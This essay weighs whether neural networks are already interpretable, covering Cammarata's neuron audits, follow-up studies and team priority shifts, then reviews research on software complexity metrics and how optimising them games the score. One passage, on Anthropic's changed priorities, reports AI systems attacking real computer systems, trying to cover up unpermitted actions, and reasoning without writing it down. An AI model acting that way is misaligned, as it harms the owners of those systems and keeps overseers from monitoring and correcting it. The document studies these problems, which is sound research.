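The case for training on sparsity assumes that ordinary networks are too tangled to read. The most famous evidence for this is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cats and cars, which Olah, Cammarata and colleagues described in 2020. Cammarata, who now works at the AI company Goodfire, has since changed position and argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that superposition was the wrong explanation for what the team saw.

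According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of an MIT Technology Review report, Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape shared by cats and cars. The 2020 work also showed a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, apparently stored there for later layers to retrieve. Cammarata later found that no subsequent neuron reads that combination.

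In most neurons, a pattern that Cammarata calls recursive generalization replaces superposition. A neuron starts with one function, new functions branch off from it, and others branch off from those. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think its functions were unrelated, but watching it develop during training would show how they are connected.

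Cammarata's main experiment was to retrain InceptionV1, keeping its size and training data the same but adding newer architectural improvements that help deep layers learn. In the original network, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. In the retrained one, 99–100% were. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smallest versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as one for many kinds of car, which split into neurons for particular kinds as the network grew. If networks overlap unrelated features when they run short of neurons, the smallest versions should instead have been the most tangled.

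This is the best evidence so far that a good constraint improves both capability and legibility. Nobody designed these architectural changes to make networks readable, and Cammarata's training included no penalty for complexity. But the evidence covers only one family of image models, and the judgement that their neurons are easy to interpret comes largely from Cammarata, who has years of practice reading networks. Cammarata calls the retrained network the first non-trivial one that felt mostly understandable.

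Cammarata gives preliminary figures from an audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. Each neuron can be active in a positive or a negative direction, and the audit treated each direction, or pole, separately. About 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata credits the difference to better tools and more modern models, but the two projects also used different standards.

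The 90% figure depends on how weak an activation can be before the auditors stop counting it. One neuron activates most strongly on text about the Titanic and more weakly on text about other voyages and steam engines, so counting the weak activations gives it more jobs. One tool also assigned this neuron unrelated jobs because it looked only at the preceding text, when the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat".

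For these reasons Cammarata warns against treating a single cleanliness score as "something precise to either optimize directly or hold too tightly". The essay includes a score mainly because early reviewers felt lost without a rough number. If the score were optimised directly, raising the cutoff for weak activations would improve it without making any neuron clearer.

### Testing the claim about neurons

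In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published a more systematic study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, of a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a large number of small sub-networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word). The researchers tested three ways in which neurons might have proved useless as units of analysis.

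Tigges and colleagues tested whether neurons mattered mostly through many weak activations that nobody could describe. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

Another possible explanation is that each neuron did too many different things. To test this, they traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped its activations by role. Most neurons had a single role, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

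The remaining question was whether short descriptions were too vague to predict anything. AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. A judge model that saw only a description then had to tell passages that activated the neuron from random text, and it was right 95% of the time. The judge also estimated how strongly the neuron activated on each token. When the researchers replaced the neuron with these estimates, they undid 73% of the recoverable damage caused by removing it. The 73% figure covers only strong activations.

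Simulation is a much harder test than detection. A description such as "text about Colorado" will usually pass the detection test even if the neuron responds to only a few texts about Colorado, because random text seldom mentions the state. Both tests also used a language model as the judge, so Goodfire's evidence has the same gap as the evidence for sparse training. Nobody has shown that people can use these descriptions to predict what the model will do.

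Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in a single model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, took the same limit, a 2.9% rise in loss, and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within it. The share fell as models grew. In Google's Gemma 3 family it went from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token still rose steeply. The same happened, less dramatically, in the other three families of ordinary dense models:

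| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Larger models are therefore simpler by one score and more complex by another, on the same data. For someone reading the neurons, the number needed matters more than the share. At ten seconds per description, reading the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for one token would take about 800 hours. An auditor with a narrow question wouldn't need to read them all, and according to inneratom-ai, earlier work by the research group Transluce showed that circuits made of neurons can be sparse and still match what the model computes. But a network can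 be far too big to understand even when every part has a clear label.

They also found that the design of mixture-of-experts models can make neurons look more selective than they are. A neuron inside an expert receives only the tokens that the router sends there, so its strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens. When they sorted the tokens in two such models with a standard clustering method instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. They haven't run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

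The choice of text also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that people wanted interpretability to explain and anticipate surprising behaviour. Descriptions that work on familiar text may fail on inputs where surprises are likely, such as gibberish, malicious prompts, or patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. testingthewaters proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. That would also be a good test for sparse models.

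Well-known researchers responded to Cammarata's essay before the November study came out, and the news summary of MIT Technology Review's report gives three of their replies. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay a hunch that doesn't make the hard problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and he thinks the essay will give people outside the field unrealistic ideas about it. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall outlook. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that Nanda also thinks Cammarata stretches the word "readable" too far. Cammarata concedes that the findings are not a full solution and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

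The November study weakens Potts's complaint, since descriptions that predict activations are more than hunches. It does little to answer Hilton, who asks how much of a model's computation researchers can explain. Someone could label every neuron correctly and still not know why the model gave a particular answer.

To show that a penalty is unnecessary, one need only show that ordinary networks are about as readable as penalised ones of the same ability, which is a lower standard than Hilton's. So far, the evidence suggests that they are less readable. In the test by Korznikov and colleagues, a language model's descriptions predicted neurons better in the sparse model than in the dense one. Their dense model was small, however, and Cammarata's argument depends partly on modern architectures and better tools for describing neurons. Nobody has compared a sparse model with a modern dense one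 using Goodfire's methods.

### Teams that have stopped aiming for full understanding

Two large interpretability teams have changed their goals. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, announced that the Google DeepMind team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on specific safety problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic. That team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how the components interact. It now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with studies of how models think at other levels of detail.

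Lindsey's reasons are largely about urgency. Developers currently catch many problems by reading what a model writes while it reasons, but this may stop working as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at reasoning this way than its predecessors. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" at the time.

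Slow programmes such as Gao's plan to work up from an interpretable GPT-1 look less attractive if the problems they should help with are already here, though full decomposition may still be possible and sparse training may still succeed. A team that works on a specific problem also depends less on simplicity scores, because it can check whether its tool detected the behaviour it was looking for.

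### What the two sides would have to settle

Much of the disagreement comes down to four questions, and experiments could answer all of them.

Feitelson's argument implies that even the best simplicity score will miss part of what makes something readable, but doesn't establish how large that part is. To find out how well scores track comprehension when nobody is optimising them, experimenters can measure how well people understand programs or models with different scores.

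A simplicity score that correlates well with legibility among ordinary models may stop doing so once models are trained to improve it. Wentworth expects a penalty to produce something sparse with the wrong structure, whereas Gao expects flaws that researchers can find and repair. To test whether the correlation holds, the people in the experiment have to read models trained at several strengths of the penalty.

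A better score might hold up for longer, but Gao's plan requires researchers to recognise when they have improved the score. If Wentworth is right, they can't do so reliably without independent evidence about the structure they are looking for. Measurements of human readers wouldn't reveal that structure directly, but they would show whether a new score had helped.

A simplicity penalty may also be unnecessary. To find out, someone would have to train a sparse model and a modern dense model to the same ability, describe both with the best available tools, and see which one people predict more accurately. If people predicted the dense model just as accurately, researchers would have little reason to train on simplicity scores, though they could still use them to report on models or choose between them.

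## Did software complexity scores track comprehension?

Software engineers have computed simplicity scores since the 1970s to find hard-to-read code without paying people to read it. Interpretability researchers now compute them for much the same reason. Feitelson cites two studies in which developers spent 58% and 70% of their time understanding code. Since the 1970s, experimenters have timed, quizzed and brain-scanned people reading programs with known scores. Those programs mostly came from open-source projects or from the experimenters themselves, and nobody had rewritten them to improve the score under test. The results therefore show how well scores track comprehension before anyone optimises for them.

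### What the scores count

The oldest score is the number of lines of code, usually leaving out blank lines and comments.

Thomas McCabe's cyclomatic complexity (1976) is the number of branching instructions in a function plus one. Code with no branches scores 1 because it still has one path through it. A switch statement, which picks one of N branches according to a value, counts as N − 1. If a condition joins several tests with "and" or "or", each test counts. McCabe suggested simplifying functions that score above 10 because they are hard to test.

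SonarSource, a company that makes code-checking tools, introduced Cognitive Complexity in the late 2010s to better reflect how hard code is to read. The score adds nothing for the base path through the code. Each loop or conditional adds 1, plus another 1 for every level of nesting around it. A switch adds 1 however many cases it has, and an unbroken run of the same logical operator also adds 1.

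These two functions show the difference:

```
int countLate(List<Order> orders) {
    int late = 0;
    for (Order o : orders) {
        if (o.isLate()) {
            late = late + 1;
        }
    }
    return late;
}

String season(int quarter) {
    switch (quarter) {
        case 1: return "winter";
        case 2: return "spring";
        case 3: return "summer";
        case 4: return "autumn";
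        default: return "unknown";
    }
}
```

`countLate` and `season` both have nine lines. The cyclomatic complexity of `countLate` is 3 (the base path, the loop and the `if`), and that of `season` is 5 (the base path and four of its five branches). Cognitive Complexity reverses the order. `countLate` scores 3, because the loop adds 1 and the `if` inside it adds 2, and `season` scores 1.

Papers differ in how they count cyclomatic complexity. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner, 2020) similarly compares a loop containing an `if` with a switch that has two cases and a default. It leaves out the base path and counts the default, which gives cyclomatic scores of 2 and 3. Under McCabe's rules both functions would score 3.

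Maurice Halstead's measures (1977) ignore branching and count symbols. Operators are symbols such as = and +, and operands are the variables and constants they act on. If a program has $N$ symbols in total and $\eta$ distinct ones, its volume is

$$V=N\log_2\eta$$

The statement `late = late + 1` has five symbols, four of them distinct. Picking each symbol from a list of four takes 2 bits, so the statement's Halstead volume is 5 × 2 = 10 bits. Volume is therefore an early kind of description length. Halstead's calculated length depends only on the numbers of distinct operators and operands, so writing the statement twice doubles its volume but leaves its calculated length the same.

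### Two large studies that seem to disagree

Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues tested 121 metrics in *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (2019). Most were computed from code, and the rest described its documentation or the reader's experience. The researchers chose 50 Java methods of 30 to 70 lines from ten well-known systems and recruited 63 people, of whom only 13 were professional developers. Each person received up to eight methods and could look things up online, as programmers normally do. When readers clicked to say they had understood a method, it disappeared and they answered three questions about it, such as what an abbreviation meant or why the method called another one.

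This produced 444 evaluations, and no metric came close to predicting them. Scalabrino and colleagues used Kendall's correlation, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The strongest correlation was 0.16 in size, which means about 58% of pairs were in the same order, or in opposite orders if the sign is negative. One of the metrics that reached 0.16 measured how coherent the text of the code was, and readers answered slightly worse when coherence was high. Of the 73 metrics left after removing near-duplicates, 51 had no correlation above 0.1 with any comprehension measure, and only one had a correlation above 0.1 with reading time.

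Combining metrics helped somewhat. The best model for predicting whether a reader would answer at least two questions correctly was wrong 33% of the time, compared with about half the time for always guessing the same answer. For reading time, the best model's predictions had a correlation of only 0.18 with the real values. Trockman and colleagues had already reanalysed the first 324 evaluations with a method that drops metrics that add little to a prediction. According to Muñoz Barón and colleagues, Trockman's team found small but significant correlations between code features and understanding, and thought a useful combined metric might be possible with more data.

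Muñoz Barón and colleagues themselves reached a much more favourable conclusion about Cognitive Complexity. They searched for experiments with public data and obtained ten, including the one by Scalabrino and colleagues. Together these covered 427 snippets and about 24,000 evaluations. None of the experimenters had set out to test Cognitive Complexity, so Muñoz Barón and colleagues computed it for every snippet, correlated it with the results of each experiment, and took weighted averages across experiments:

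| Comprehension measure | Experiments | Snippets | Pooled correlation | Range across experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 9 | 327 | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
| Correct answers | 6 | 269 | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 |
| Ratings of how easy the code is | 4 | 203 | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 |
| Slowness and errors combined | 6 | 269 | 0.40 | −0.10 to 0.68 |
| Brain deactivation, a sign of concentration | 1 | 12 | 0.00 | −0.20 to 0.20 (three brain areas) |

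All the signs except the last are as expected, since complex code should take longer, produce fewer correct answers and get lower ratings. But the ranges are wide, and in at least one experiment people answered *more* questions correctly about code with higher Cognitive Complexity.

The evidence is weaker than the total of 24,000 evaluations makes it sound. About half come from one experiment in which 121 students rated 100 very short snippets, and that experiment contributes only to the ratings row.

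### What averaging does to a correlation

One study found almost nothing and another found a correlation of 0.54 partly because they used different scales. For normally distributed data, a Kendall correlation of 0.16 corresponds to about 0.25 on the Pearson scale that Muñoz Barón and colleagues used for their averages. Scalabrino and colleagues also chose methods of similar length, which left less variation in size for any metric to detect.

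The biggest difference is probably that Scalabrino and colleagues correlated metrics with individual evaluations, whereas Muñoz Barón and colleagues first averaged all the readers of each snippet. Averaging cancels out much of the difference between readers. Suppose a score has a correlation of 0.6 with how easy a program is on average, and that this average ease accounts for a fifth of the variance in individual results. The score's correlation with one person's result is

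$$0.6\times\sqrt{0.2}=0.27$$

With nine different readers per program, the remaining four-fifths of the variance shrinks to a ninth of its size, and the correlation becomes

$$0.6\times\sqrt{\frac{0.2}{0.2+0.8/9}}=0.50$$

Nothing about the score or the programs has changed.

Real data show the same effect. For *Early Career Developers' Perceptions of Code Understandability* (2023), Esposito, Janes and colleagues had 216 developers with one to four years of Java experience rate how easy 12 classes (units of code that contain many functions) were to understand. Individual ratings had a rank correlation of −0.38 with cyclomatic complexity and −0.33 with Cognitive Complexity. If the ratings for each class are averaged first, using the paper's published rating counts, the correlations are about −0.8 and −0.7.

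The relevant figure depends on the use. A company that wants its code to be readable for hundreds of developers should care about the average. If one auditor has to understand one program, the correlation for individuals matters, and it is much weaker.

### A score for readers against a count of lines

Muñoz Barón and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.54 for Cognitive Complexity, a score designed with readers in mind, but they didn't compute the same averages for older scores, so the figure doesn't show whether it improves on them. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the “Cognitive Complexity” Measure*, Lavazza, Abualkishik and colleagues (2022) used the same ten data sets to compare Cognitive Complexity with lines of code, cyclomatic complexity, nesting depth and Halstead's measures. For each score, they trained models to predict the comprehension measures and tested every prediction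 on a snippet that the model had not been trained on.

Cognitive Complexity predicted comprehension about as well as the other scores. When it was the only input, the average error in predicting time ranged from 13% to 50% of the mean, depending on the experiment. It beat every other available score in one of 13 comparisons on time. Across all the comprehension measures, its accuracy differed negligibly from that of cyclomatic complexity in 23 of 29 comparisons. Against lines of code, the difference was negligible in 20 comparisons, favoured Cognitive Complexity in four and favoured the line count in five. Adding Cognitive Complexity to models that already used the older scores made almost no difference.

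The likely reason is that most of these scores partly measure size. A longer function usually has more branches, symbols and nesting. Feitelson cites several studies that found that cyclomatic complexity correlates very strongly with lines of code, although others found that complexity varies widely among individual functions of similar length. Size also affects the comprehension measure directly, since sixty lines take longer to read than ten even if every line is trivial. A score could therefore correlate with time without measuring how difficult each line is.

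Summing complexity over a class can mislead. One class that Esposito and colleagues used had a cyclomatic complexity of 110 and a Cognitive Complexity of 0. It contained unimplemented functions, and its cyclomatic total was probably high because each function adds 1 for its base path, even if it does nothing. The class ranked among the three most complex of the twelve by cyclomatic complexity, but among the simplest by Cognitive Complexity. Readers gave it an average rating of 3.2, near the middle of a scale from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy).

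### Holding the task fixed

Experimenters can partly separate the effects of complexity from those of size by writing several versions of a program that do the same job. Feitelson describes three experiments of this kind.

In one, 220 professional developers worked out what short programs would print. Some of the programs checked whether a number fell within any of several ranges, using nested `if` statements, one long condition or a loop. The table gives the developers' results, along with the scores that follow from the rules above for the two-range versions that Feitelson prints. (Cognitive Complexity also adds 1 for an `else`.)

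| Version | Cyclomatic | Cognitive | Average time | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested `if` statements | 5 | 11 | 16.7 s | 17.5% |
| One long condition | 5 | 4 | 23.5 s | 8.2% |
| Loop over an array | 4 | 4 | 35.0 s | 45.0% |
| Loop with arithmetic | 4 | 4 | 46.6 s | 32.5% |

Both scores track comprehension poorly here. Cyclomatic complexity rates the loops as slightly simpler than the other versions, although people took about twice as long on them and made far more errors. Cognitive Complexity gives by far its worst score to the nested version, which people finished fastest. The nested version is also the longest, so a line count would also have rated it the most complex. Feitelson suggests giving loops twice the weight of `if` statements as a first estimate, but stresses that many more experiments are needed.

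The developers also read seven versions of a simple loop, all with the same cyclomatic complexity, and listed the values its counter would take. The standard version, which counts up from 0 and stops before n, took about 17 seconds, and around 10% of the developers got it wrong. When the loop started at 1 and stopped one step early, they took about as long, but more than half made a mistake. Many apparently expected the standard loop and didn't notice the changes. Loops that counted down took about four seconds longer.

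The experiment on repeated code used eye tracking. Twenty students read functions written either with a repeated structure or without one. One of the functions replaced each pixel of an image with the median of its neighbourhood, which requires special treatment at the edges. The repetitive version checked for each of the eight neighbours in turn. It had 49 lines and a cyclomatic complexity of 18, compared with 33 lines and 13 for the other version. Yet readers understood the repetitive version faster and rated it as easier. They studied the first few repetitions carefully and barely looked at the last ones, spending about 40% less time on each repetition than on the one before. If one block costs a reader $C$, then eight copies cost

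$$C\,(1+0.6+0.6^2+\dots+0.6^7)\approx 2.5\,C$$

whereas cyclomatic complexity would count the branches in all eight copies in full. Halstead's calculated length ignores exact repetition, so it should be less prone to this error.

The third experiment tested whether variable names affect comprehension. Nine professional developers tried to work out what functions from popular Java packages did, with either the original variable names or letters (a, b, c). For one function, developers with the original names needed 2 to 7 minutes, and those with letters needed 12 to 22. The original names also helped with two other functions. For the remaining three, they made no clear difference to the time, and all four mistakes that Feitelson reports for those functions came from developers who had the original names. In one function, for example, the length of one string was called `length` and the length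 of another was called `size`. Renaming a variable consistently changes none of the scores described above, so they don't measure a factor that can triple the time needed.

These experiments show large differences that the scores miss, but they don't measure how often such cases occur in ordinary code. The experimenters wrote the loops and repetitive functions to isolate one feature. A score can fail on such pairs and still correlate with reading time across a varied collection of programs, where size and branching differ much more.

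### The comprehension measures disagree

In the table of pooled correlations, Cognitive Complexity is a fair predictor of time and a very poor predictor of correct answers. Muñoz Barón and colleagues think readers compensate for difficult code by slowing down. If everyone kept reading until they were 90% sure, they would answer about 90% of questions correctly whatever the code, and only the time would show which programs were hard. But people didn't realise that the loop that started at 1 was difficult, so they made errors without slowing down, and measuring time doesn't detect that sort of problem.

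People's own judgement is not a reliable substitute either. In Scalabrino and colleagues' data, readers said they had understood the method in about 69% of evaluations, but in roughly 29% of those cases they failed to answer two of the three questions correctly. Lavazza and colleagues describe an experiment by Börstler and Paech in which comments made code seem more readable but did not improve comprehension.

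How well a complexity score tracks comprehension also depends on the type of question. Kasto and Whalley examined the final exam answers of 93 students in a Java course. Scalabrino and colleagues and Muñoz Barón and colleagues both discuss this study. Cyclomatic complexity and nesting depth correlated with how well students traced code by hand to find its output, but neither correlated significantly with how well they explained the code's purpose in plain English. The same score may therefore be less useful to someone who needs to know a program's purpose than to someone who needs to predict its behaviour.

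In *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies*, Arvan, De Silva and colleagues (2026) examined which measures of comprehension are reliable. Five senior software engineers ranked eight code snippets by difficulty over three rounds, seeing anonymous summaries of one another's views between rounds. Then 44 students read the same snippets, which gave 14 comprehension measures to compare with the experts' ranking. The time students took to work out a program's output for a given input matched it best. Students' ratings and the marks for their written summaries matched it weakly. Questions about syntax, such as how many loops the code contains, had near-zero or negative correlations with it.

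That is some support for giving the correlation with time more weight than the others. But with only eight snippets, a correlation has to be around 0.7 or more to be distinguishable from chance. The benchmark is also a considered opinion about which code is hard, and experts can be wrong about what other people find confusing. And the scores barely predict correctness, the measure that experimenters use most often. Arvan and colleagues' updated survey of the field counts 80 studies that measured correctness and 50 that measured time.

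Brain scans have not solved these problems so far. *Benefits of Applying Software Design Patterns to Backend Rust Applications* (2026) reports that a 2021 study by Peitek and colleagues found some metrics that predicted cognitive load in particular areas of the brain, but none that predicted overall effort. Muñoz Barón and colleagues describe an earlier scanning study, also led by Peitek, that used 12 code snippets. Readers concentrated harder on code with high values of Halstead's measures and of DepDegree, which counts how often one part of a program uses a value set by another. Lines of code had the weakest correlations, and higher cyclomatic complexity went with less concentration. Peitek and colleagues warned that the sample was too small to rely on. Still, it is plausible that keeping track of values is more tiring than following branches.

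### How much depends on the reader

Scalabrino and colleagues also found that results varied slightly more between readers of the same method than between methods read by the same person. For correctness, the variances were 0.13 and 0.12. Even a perfect score based only on the code could not have predicted most of these individual results.

A small replication supports the same conclusion. In 2023 Lavazza and other colleagues had three master's students with similar skills fix bugs in 28 Java methods, and used code metrics to predict how long each fix would take. The typical error was 27% to 32%, which suggested a moderate relationship. In *A Replicated Study on Factors Affecting Software Understandability*, Kapitsaki, Lavazza and colleagues repeated the experiment in Cyprus with seven undergraduates whose training varied more, and found no correlation between any metric and the time taken.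 Their best models had errors of 42% and 48%, even after excluding every task that students failed. When several students fixed the same method, the slowest often took almost twice as long as the fastest.

Kapitsaki and colleagues conclude that code metrics matter only when readers have similar skills. But one experiment had three people and the other had seven, so chance could easily explain the difference between their results. The students also reported their own times. The replication does improve on most of the literature by using fairly complex code, with an average Cognitive Complexity of 16.5. In the ten data sets that Muñoz Barón and colleagues collected, the medians were between 1 and 7.5, and only two sets included any snippet above 15, the default threshold at which SonarSource's tool flags a function.

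### Learning to predict comprehension

De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro (2026) tested trained models instead of simple counts in *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction*. They used ten types of model, including two large language models, with 150 Java snippets and 12,540 human measurements. Given one snippet, the models had to predict measures such as how people would rate it and whether they would answer questions about it correctly. The models often failed to beat trivial strategies such as always giving the most common answer. The best average improvement over the better of two such strategies was 33.4%.

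The models did much better at judging which of two snippets was easier, or whether they were about the same. When the target was the average result over many readers, they beat the trivial strategies in 96.8% of the setups tested, by up to 159.8%. These percentages are relative to a different baseline for each task, so they don't mean the models were nearly always right. When De Silva and colleagues asked the models to make the same comparison for a particular developer, the results varied more, as expected from the earlier arithmetic about averages.

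That is encouraging for using a score to choose between alternatives, since the score only has to rank them correctly. It is less helpful for setting a fixed limit, which requires knowing how hard a program is by itself.

Researchers have also looked for better inputs. De Silva and colleagues report a small correlation between how easily automatic tools can verify a program and how well people understand it. But *Verifier Warnings Do Not Improve Comprehensibility Prediction* (2026) found that adding the tools' warnings to a prediction model didn't help. *Can Perplexity Serve as a Cognitive Signal for Code Understandability?* (2026) investigates whether code that a language model finds hard to predict is also hard for people to understand. *NRevisit* (2025) derives difficulty from a programmer's eye movements instead of from code alone. That may well be more accurate, but it makes NRevisit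 a measure of comprehension that needs a human reader every time.

### How strong the link is

The pooled correlations can replace the assumed value of 0.5 in the earlier calculation about picking the best of 1,000 models. If that calculation's other assumptions hold, the program with the lowest Cognitive Complexity out of 1,000 ordinary programs should have an average reading time about 1.75 standard deviations below the mean. Its average rating should be 0.94 standard deviations better than the mean, and its rate of correct answers only 0.42 standard deviations better. If people answer 60% of questions correctly about a typical program, with a standard deviation of 10 points across programs, they would answer about 64% correctly about this one.

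Cyclomatic complexity or a plain count of lines would probably do about as well, given how little Lavazza and colleagues found to separate them.

Esposito and colleagues found that developers generally considered classes with low scores easy to understand but disagreed widely about classes with high scores. A low score may therefore be better evidence that code is easy than a high score is that it is hard, at least for code that nobody has rewritten to get a low score.

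## What happened when software scores became targets

Programs that nobody has rewritten to lower their scores can't show what such rewriting does. In *Software Complexity Measurement*, Kearney, Sedlmeyer and colleagues (1986) argued that a complexity score only needs to rise and fall with difficulty if a manager uses it to decide how many people to assign to a program, but that if the manager uses it to judge programmers, every reduction in the score must also improve the program. They predicted that once contracts or salaries depend on the score, "programmers will soon be writing programs that will minimize the measure".

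Even a strong correlation between a score and errors doesn't show that lowering the score would reduce errors. Kearney and colleagues cite a finding that the number of changes programmers make during development correlates at 0.8 with the number of errors. The changes are probably a sign that the programmer was having trouble, so a rule against changes would leave the errors in place. Similarly, heavier basketball players score more, but making players gain weight wouldn't be a sensible way to raise a team's scoring average.

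Kearney and colleagues call a measure robust if programmers can't lower it through incidental changes. Other researchers had checked whether good practices, such as dividing a program into modules, lowered the standard scores, and found only mixed evidence that they did. Kearney and colleagues thought even consistent evidence would prove little, because some other way of lowering the score might make the program worse. Under their standard, every reduction has to improve the program, however the programmer achieves it. Hardly any score could fully meet that standard, but in practice it would be enough if the reductions that people and search programs actually find helped.

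### One function or five

The easiest way to lower a function's score is to cut the function up. This one works out a delivery fee. It charges 5 for each heavy item, doubles the total for orders from abroad, and never charges more than 50:

```
int fee(Order o) {
    int fee = 0;
    for (Item i : o.items) {
        if (i.isHeavy()) {
            fee = fee + 5;
        }
    }
    if (o.isAbroad()) {
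        fee = fee * 2;
    }
    if (fee > 50) {
        fee = 50;
    }
    return fee;
}
```

The next version does exactly the same:

```
int fee(Order o) {
    return capped(doubledAbroad(o, heavyItems(o)));
}

int heavyItems(Order o) {
    int fee = 0;
    for (Item i : o.items) {
        fee = fee + surcharge(i);
    }
    return fee;
}

int surcharge(Item i) {
    if (i.isHeavy()) {
        return 5;
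    }
    return 0;
}

int doubledAbroad(Order o, int fee) {
    if (o.isAbroad()) {
        return fee * 2;
    }
    return fee;
}

int capped(int fee) {
    if (fee > 50) {
        return 50;
    }
    return fee;
}
```

| | One function | Five functions |
|---|---|---|
| Highest cyclomatic complexity of any function | 5 | 2 |
| Total cyclomatic complexity | 5 | 9 |
| Highest Cognitive Complexity of any function | 5 | 1 |
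| Total Cognitive Complexity | 5 | 4 |
| Longest function | 15 lines | 7 lines |
| Total length | 15 lines | 28 lines |

Suppose a reader wants the fee for an order from abroad with three heavy items. In the first version, they read from top to bottom and get 15, then 30, which is under the limit. In the second, they have to look up four other functions, which run in the reverse of their order on the line. Someone who only wants the gist may well prefer the second version, because the function names summarise the steps. But naming the functions `f1` to `f4` instead would remove that advantage without changing any score in the table.

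If a programmer spreads *b* branches over *n* functions, the total cyclomatic complexity is *b* + *n* and the average per function is 1 + *b*/*n*. More splitting always brings the average closer to 1, the lowest possible value, however complicated the task is. A cap on each function's score therefore rewards programmers who keep splitting, whereas a cap on the total discourages any splitting because each new function adds 1.

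A score that counts connections between functions has the opposite loophole. Kearney and colleagues discuss a measure by Henry and Kafura, who defined the complexity of a procedure as

$$\text{length}\times(\text{fan-in}\times\text{fan-out})^2$$

where fan-in and fan-out count the flows of information into and out of it. A procedure of 100 lines with four flows each way scores 25,600. If it splits cleanly into two procedures of 50 lines with two flows each way, they score 800 each. Henry and Kafura hoped that this would encourage well-separated modules. But the lowest score of all goes to a program written as one giant module, which has no flows between procedures to count.

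### Letting a computer chase the score

A programmer finds such loopholes one at a time, but search-based refactoring can find thousands. Refactoring is changing the structure of code without changing what it does, and *A survey of search-based refactoring for software maintenance* (Mohan and Greer, 2018) describes how to automate it. A search program applies a random refactoring, recomputes one or more metrics, and undoes the edit unless the result is better. It repeats this until it runs out of time or useful edits. This simple version, hill climbing, can get stuck where every single edit makes the score worse but some combination of edits would improve it. Simulated annealing reduces the risk by sometimes accepting a worse score, especially early in the search.

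The procedure is a good small-scale model of training on a simplicity score. It also has the advantage that refactoring preserves the program's behaviour, so any change in the score comes from structure, whereas a sparsity penalty usually changes what a network computes as well as how it computes it.

In *An experimental search-based approach to cohesion metric evaluation* (2016), Ó Cinnéide, Hemati Moghadam and colleagues used such a search to study five cohesion metrics. Cohesion is roughly how well the parts of a class belong together. If all five metrics measure the same property, an edit that improves one score should usually improve the others.

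The definitions of two of these metrics show how their scores can diverge. Tight Class Cohesion (TCC) is the share of pairs of methods (the functions in a class) that have at least one of the class's fields (its variables) in common. Low-level Similarity-based Class Cohesion (LSCC) is the share of method pairs in which both methods use a given field, averaged over all the fields. A class with two methods and one field that both use scores 1 on either measure. Adding a field that neither method uses leaves TCC at 1 but lowers LSCC to 1/2.

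In the first experiment, the search ran on eight open-source Java systems for up to five days each and kept any edit that improved at least one of the five metrics. It kept 3,451 edits. Comparing each of the ten pairs of metrics on every edit gave 34,510 comparisons. The two metrics agreed in 45% of these, one improved while the other got worse in 38%, and only one changed in 17%.

This figure depends on how the search chose its edits. According to Ó Cinnéide and colleagues, random refactorings tend to make all the metrics worse, which would count as agreement, but the search discarded such edits. Disagreement would probably be less common among unselected edits. This is a problem for anyone who relies on a correlation measured on ordinary programs, because an optimiser looks only for improvements, and two scores that fall together whenever a program deteriorates may still differ on which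 changes would improve it.

### Driving two metrics apart

The later experiments brought the total to more than 78,000 refactorings on ten systems. In some of them, the search set one metric against another by accepting an edit only if the first improved while the second got worse or stayed the same. A separate search accepted only edits that improved both. Taking all its pairs together, every metric except Sensitive Class Cohesion (SCOM) was easier to improve alongside the others than against them, so the metrics do have something in common. SCOM was easier to set against each of the others than to improve alongside them. When the search improved SCOM in the runs that set it against another metric, the other metric got worse 81% of the time.

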